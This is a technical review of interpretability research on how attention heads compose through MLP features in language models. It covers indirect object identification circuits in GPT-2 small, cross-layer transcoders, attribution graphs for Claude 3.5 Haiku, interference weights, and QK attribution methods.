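Ge and colleagues traced one prompt in two versions, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The features they found belong largely to the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by path patching. Both accounts include name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, and S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 8.10. The feature graph adds S-inhibition head 7.6 and previous-token heads 3.2 and 4.1 (the last is perhaps a typo for 4.11), and its list of matching roles has no duplicate-token heads.

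The features also suggest how an induction head's output comes to act as a pointer, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". That token is "and" if the sentence began "John and Mary", and "went" if it began "Mary and John went". The copied token therefore indicates which side of "and" the repeated name was on, so no MLP layer has to convert it into a pointer.

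The circuits for the "John and Mary" and "Mary and John" versions use the same heads but quite different features. In the "John and Mary" version, features of the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to the name that follows "and". In the "Mary and John" version, the repeated "John" suppresses those features, and the name movers attend using a different feature, which marks the first mention of a name likely to be the main topic.

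The feature for "a name after 'and'" seems the most likely to be a transcoder feature between two heads. It combines the identity of the current token with the output of previous-token heads, and it enters the name movers' keys. MLP layers are well suited to combining information this way, and if a transcoder feature does this, the route runs from previous-token head through MLP layer to name mover. Head-level accounts of IOI hardly mention this route because they concentrate on the queries. But Ge and colleagues describe their reading as "non-rigorous", and it rests on two prompts.

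### Testing the "and" signal

Kissane and colleagues reached the same conclusion about "and" by a different route and tested it with causal interventions. Hundreds of features in attention layer 5 are active at the repeated name, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed individually. All three are active on repeated tokens that earlier appeared next to "and". The same three stood out when the researchers patched features only along the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values.

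They then replaced the output of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with the output from altered prompts. One set of altered prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%. Six substitutes for "and" gave between 29% and 68%. This is much stronger evidence than either set of features alone, because the test does not use an autoencoder.

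They also expanded one part of the circuit, the direct route from layer-5 features through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the queries of name mover 9.9. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the attention score that this route gives the second name, and pairs involving an error term explained about 15%. The eight feature pairs raised attention to "Mary" on "John and Mary" prompts and lowered attention to "John" on "Mary and John" prompts. So the S-inhibition heads work partly by boosting the right name on one type of prompt.

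The 62% is a share of the direct route only, because the expansion is defined to skip the MLP layers. The key features come from autoencoders trained on the whole residual stream, so they can include information about the name that earlier MLP layers added.

### Where the features fail

To see which roles they could study, Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of every attention layer containing a given type of head with a reconstruction of that output, then tested the model on indirect object identification (IOI).

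| Head role | Layers replaced together | Reconstruction on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | Poor because of layer 0; layer 3 alone is good |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | Good |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Good |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | Poor |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 9, 10, 11 | Poor |

Kissane and colleagues could not study the whole circuit at feature level because the features learned for the late layers, taken together, do not reproduce what those layers do. Individual name-mover features exist, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as their main sources. They suggest that the middle layers hold general features like "this token is a repeat", whereas the late layers need a separate, rarely active feature for each name, which is harder to learn.

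Some of the failure may come from how few features they allowed. Their layer-8 autoencoder has about 20 active features per token and recovers 76% of the loss. The one Ge and colleagues trained for the same layer has 122 and recovers 89%, though the two percentages may be measured against different baselines. Either way, the weakest features lie on the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers, and removing that link hurts the head-level circuit most.

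Kissane and colleagues built a tool that traces one attention feature back to another, but it has to stop at every MLP layer. Ge and colleagues' transcoders allow tracing through those layers, but with a larger error.

### Larger models

Replications in larger models mostly concern attention heads. Besides the IOI chain in GPT-2 medium, a similar set of heads exists in Pythia 160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists that model's S-inhibition heads and four name movers (8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7), based on earlier work by Tigges and colleagues.

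Beyond that size the evidence is thinner. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Removing three heads eliminated 80% of IOI performance in Pythia 6.9B, and removing one did so in each Qwen2.5 model. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, though, that head is in layer 0 and cannot read any other head's output, so it cannot be a name mover acting on an inhibition signal. The experiment shows that IOI depends on few heads in these models, but not whether those heads are linked as in GPT-2.

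*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. It therefore looks for the IOI head types in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE instead. The two tests presumably used different prompts, in which case the GPT-2 circuit may account for a narrower skill than indirect object identification in general.

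Among the feature-level findings, induction has been reproduced in the most models. Kissane and colleagues found induction features in every model they examined, including Gemma 2B, where they studied one layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) applied the feature-pair method of Ge and colleagues to a two-layer model. It recovered a clear induction graph but did not find more interesting graphs involving transcoder features, and it attributes this to the model's limited abilities. The evidence for the "and" signal still comes from GPT-2 small alone.

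The two heads that carry out induction can connect directly in one model and through an MLP layer in another. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. The inputs to the matching head's queries, keys and values came mainly through the MLP layer before it.

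## Attribution graphs and the explanation of attention patterns

Ge and colleagues traced features through a 12-layer model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built similar graphs for larger models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs can follow a signal from one attention head through MLP features to another head, but they treat the attention patterns as fixed. A later method tries to explain those patterns too.

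### Cross-layer transcoders

Each transcoder in GPT-2 small imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. It has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr) \qquad\quad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

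Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the reconstruction of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten long chains of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting graph no longer has the same causal structure as the model. One feature in a graph may stand for several consecutive MLP layers, so the graph cannot show how many layers a route between heads passes through.

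The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The 18-layer model kept its top prediction on half of the test prompts when the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced all its MLP layers. The test deliberately used hard cases, in which the original model had predicted the token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

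### From transcoder to graph

Because the replacement is this imprecise, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They add the reconstruction errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

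$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^\top J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell} \qquad\quad J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths}} \;\prod_{\text{steps}} \pi$$

The source's activation is $a_s$, its decoder vector for layer $\ell$ is $d_s^\ell$, and the target's encoder vector is $e_t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the sum over all paths by which the source's output can reach the target without passing through another MLP layer. A step $\pi$ that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the head's attention weight and OV matrix.

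A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

### Michael Jordan as a graph

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. The graph for this prompt contains a complete path from one attention head through an MLP feature to another attention head.

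At the token "Jordan", a feature in layer 1 responds to the pair "Michael Jordan". Transcoder features take input only from their own position, so an earlier head must have moved information about "Michael" to "Jordan". Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities then promote features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The model makes its prediction at "of", so a later head must move this information from "Jordan" to "of". Some of the Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the output, which pass through attention heads but no other MLP features.

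A parallel path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group, the score of "basketball" changed a lot, but the other group changed much less. This agrees with both the gather, look up and extract account of factual recall and Chughtai and colleagues' view that separate contributions add up.

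*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes Haiku's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for "Texas", a word that isn't in the prompt, combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate Texas step affects the answer.

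None of these graphs shows why the heads attended where they did. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph links "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the matching letters, but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the method leaves out.

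The gap is worse for induction. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features to the output, but it does not show that the repeated "Aunt" caused the model to attend to "Sally". It omits the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, which started this line of research.

The validation experiments cannot reveal this gap because they also hold the attention patterns at their original values, so they test only V-composition. Ameisen and colleagues note that even for V-composition, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the prediction, so the informative results are the effects further along the path. Over 20 prompts, the influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature.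 After a perturbation, the corrected model and the original agreed fairly well one layer later and increasingly poorly in subsequent layers.

### Why a graph belongs to one prompt

As Dunefsky and colleagues showed for single-layer transcoders, the vectors and OV matrices in an edge are fixed, while the activations, attention weights and normalisation scales vary with the prompt. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and the fixed product of the two vectors and one head's OV matrix is 3. If the head gives the source token an attention weight of 0.5, the edge weight is 3. On a prompt where the attention weight is 0.02, the edge weight is 0.12, and pruning would probably delete the edge.

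Researchers therefore often trace many prompts and look for what recurs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the Qwen-3 models write, manage and read stored notes about a user. They built 200 graphs for each operation, again with attention frozen, and kept the 50 to 200 features that recurred most.

In the smallest model, the features for managing notes had a clear causal effect. The researchers detected no effect from the features for writing and reading notes, although the model still answered about a third of the test questions correctly. They looked for causal contributions only within the MLP pathway they traced, so they would have found nothing if the model reads its notes mainly by directing attention to the right place. The computation might also be spread over more features than the ten they removed.

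Freezing attention patterns is also standard outside language models. Mazur and colleagues fix the attention probabilities when they trace image generators, and each of their graphs explains one feature at one position and one generation step.

### Interference between fixed weights

Using the fixed weights alone would avoid these limits. When two features act at the same token position, part of the influence of one on the other travels through the residual stream without passing through any head. This part is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

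$$V_{st} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\Bigr) \cdot e_t$$

The sum is over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the residual stream. A table of these weights for all pairs of features would describe the transcoder's same-position connections on any text.

In practice, the table contains many weights that are caused by interference. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the millions of features it represents, so the vectors of unrelated features overlap and their dot products are not zero. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them, which never affects the output. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features not clearly connected to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the most extreme positive weights joined features that were never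 active together in about 150 million tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that avoiding interference was the main reason for using graphs of single prompts.

Connections between features are easier to interpret in a restricted domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features that detect that the two numbers end in 6 and 9. But these weights describe only what happens within one token position, after attention heads have moved information about both numbers to the equals sign.

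Another correction weights each connection by how often the two features are active together:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the source and $j$ is the target. TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If the fraction equals 20, a virtual weight of 0.1 becomes 2, while a weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. The corrected list for the game feature was much easier to interpret.

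Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of TWERA. It makes many tiny weights large, so the result depends as much on the statistics of the text as on the weights. It also discards important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably prevents another from activating is never active alongside it. In addition, TWERA leaves out every connection that runs through an attention head, including both head steps of a head-MLP-head route.

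*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) rewrites a one-layer transformer, including its attention heads, as a set of fixed weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Some of these weights are for the heads' OV and QK circuits. The rewrite expands the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights.

The study measures a weight's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises without it. The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

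Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even the remaining 15% would be about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the model.

Another example shows why direct and head-mediated weights have to be read together. One feature is active on newlines, but its strongest direct inputs come from token positions. An attention route contributes nearly the opposite amount for each position, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Position therefore has little effect on the feature, though either set of weights alone would suggest that it matters.

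The Transformer Circuits Thread study covers only the first half of the route from one head through an MLP layer to another, because a one-layer model has heads that feed an MLP layer but no heads that read from it.

### WeightLens and CircuitLens

If an analyst could tell from the weights alone when a feature is active, they would know in advance which mediated routes a prompt can use. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with a method called WeightLens, which assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others.

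1. Multiply a feature's encoder vector by all token embeddings and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
2. Multiply it by the decoder vectors of features in earlier layers, and add the tokens that describe the strongest of them.
3. Run the model on these tokens and keep only those that do activate the feature.

For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods. Such features are less common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also observe that many of the strongest fixed connections reappear in attribution graphs for relevant prompts, but that others do not hold across contexts, so the method needs step 3.

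CircuitLens deals with features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts that activate a feature, some weakly and some strongly, and identifies the heads, source tokens and earlier features that contributed most in each text. It then groups texts whose contributors overlap, and a separate language model describes each group.

The grouping can catch cases like the citation feature that Dunefsky and colleagues studied without a person comparing graphs. That feature received the year through different heads on different prompts. CircuitLens's descriptions hold for the sampled texts, not for all inputs, and it traces a head's effect on a feature but not the later head that reads the feature.

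### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Ge and colleagues had explained a few heads' attention by ranking pairs of query-side and key-side features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, bring such pairs into attribution graphs. They write the whole attention score as a sum over pairs, whose terms they call QK attributions:

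$$\mathrm{score}(q, k) = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \,\bigl(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\bigr) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Feature $i$ is active at the query position $q$ and feature $j$ at the key position $k$. The product in parentheses is a fixed weight for each pair of features, while the activations depend on the prompt.

In models with rotary position embeddings, the weight of a pair also changes with the distance between the two tokens. The sum explains a score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. An analyst can inspect the terms at those positions, but the method does not yet identify which ones mattered.

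### Which heads carried an edge

QK attributions are useful only if the analyst knows which heads to examine. The edges of a transcoder-based graph do not identify these heads, because each edge sums all the paths between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or bypass them all at each layer. Over five layers, this gives $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes, not counting the different token positions the signal could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, since their features can also be many layers apart.

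Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in neighbouring layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per edge. The part of an edge that head $h$ carries, its head loading, is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \bigl(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\bigr)\, A^{h}_{ts}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the decoder vectors of the two features and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP layer or stays in the residual stream. In principle, an analyst could use this split to follow a signal through a head, an MLP layer and another head, and to see at each step how much passed through the MLP.

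But the MLP part is no longer linear in the features, a problem transcoders were meant to remove. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that these attributions may be hard to interpret or specific to the prompt. They preferred this design because two alternatives that keep the transcoders accumulated more error, so error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the examples show

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers much of the missing induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. These heads write information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally".

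To test the second part, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They suspect they had to alter so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

For the variant "Aunt Mary Sue", two separate matches contribute to the attention score. One pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other pairs two aunt-or-uncle features. The cross-terms between them are weak, so a single direction cannot describe how these heads match tokens. This is further evidence that keys are harder to describe than the one-dimensional signal Merullo and colleagues found between S-inhibition heads and a name mover.

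A multiple-choice question is a closer example of K-composition through an MLP layer. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. The heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They attend more strongly when the context requires choosing between options. Haiku's answer changed when the researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to another option.

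The "correct answer" feature seems to combine "1945" with information from the question about the end of the war, which a head must have moved to the feature's position. The feature would then connect that head to a later head's keys. The connection from the first head to the feature remains unclear because error nodes hide the inputs from the question, and nothing shows that an MLP layer combined the information.

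When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and "discordance" heads do so if the two clash. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguish $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$. The eigenvalues of their QK matrices, which do not depend on the prompt, tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. This is consistent with the heads comparing properties in general, though the published tests cover only a few kinds of statement.

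### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Transcoders replace MLP layers with features, and researchers have tried to do the same for attention. If this worked, a graph could have fixed weights for both kinds of layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

They first trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate a real one. Some of its heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but training was hard to get right. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* trains a related replacement layer.

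Multitoken transcoders worked better. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one position and writes to it at another, using a fixed mixture of the real heads' attention patterns to move its activation. Many of these features were easy to interpret. When Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Autoencoders trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer.

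Both results suggest that a single function is often spread over several heads and several layers. If so, a pair of individual heads may be the wrong unit for studying composition in larger models. The interventions on up to 10% of Haiku's heads also suggest this.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they do not explain those patterns. QK diagonalization is meant to explain them. It passes a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature at the same index. An analyst would then read one list of matched features instead of every possible pair. Training adjusts the encoders so that the summed scores, after a softmax, reproduce the head's attention pattern.

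So far the method has not reproduced real patterns accurately with few active features. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more features did not help. Some of the induction features were quite specific, such as one that matches surnames. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a single direction on each of the query and key sides is too simple for most attention, and have moved on to features with several directions.

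### How much of a route holds for every input

An earlier section listed the factors in a route from head to feature to head that are the same for every prompt. The newer methods explain some of the factors that vary.

| Part of the route | Best available description | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender writes into the feature | Sender's OV matrix and the encoder vector | All, but interference obscures which connections matter |
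| When the feature is active | WeightLens, or CircuitLens if context matters | Most inputs for features tied to tokens; a sample of texts for the rest |
| What the receiver copies from the feature | Decoder vector and the receiver's OV matrix | All, with the same interference |
| Which heads carry the signal | Head loadings | One prompt at a time |
| Why those heads attend there | QK attributions | One prompt at a time, apart from the fixed weight of each feature pair |

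The content of a V-composition route is therefore its best-explained part. For a feature tied to a few tokens, an analyst can work out from the weights what the feature responds to and what a given later head would copy from it. The analyst still has to run the prompt to see whether either head attends to the right place.

Research on Q- and K-composition is less advanced. None of the studies above both describes a complete Q- or K-composition route through an MLP feature and shows that it holds on text in general. Much more is known about single prompts, where the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice examples explain attention patterns that earlier graphs had to take as given.
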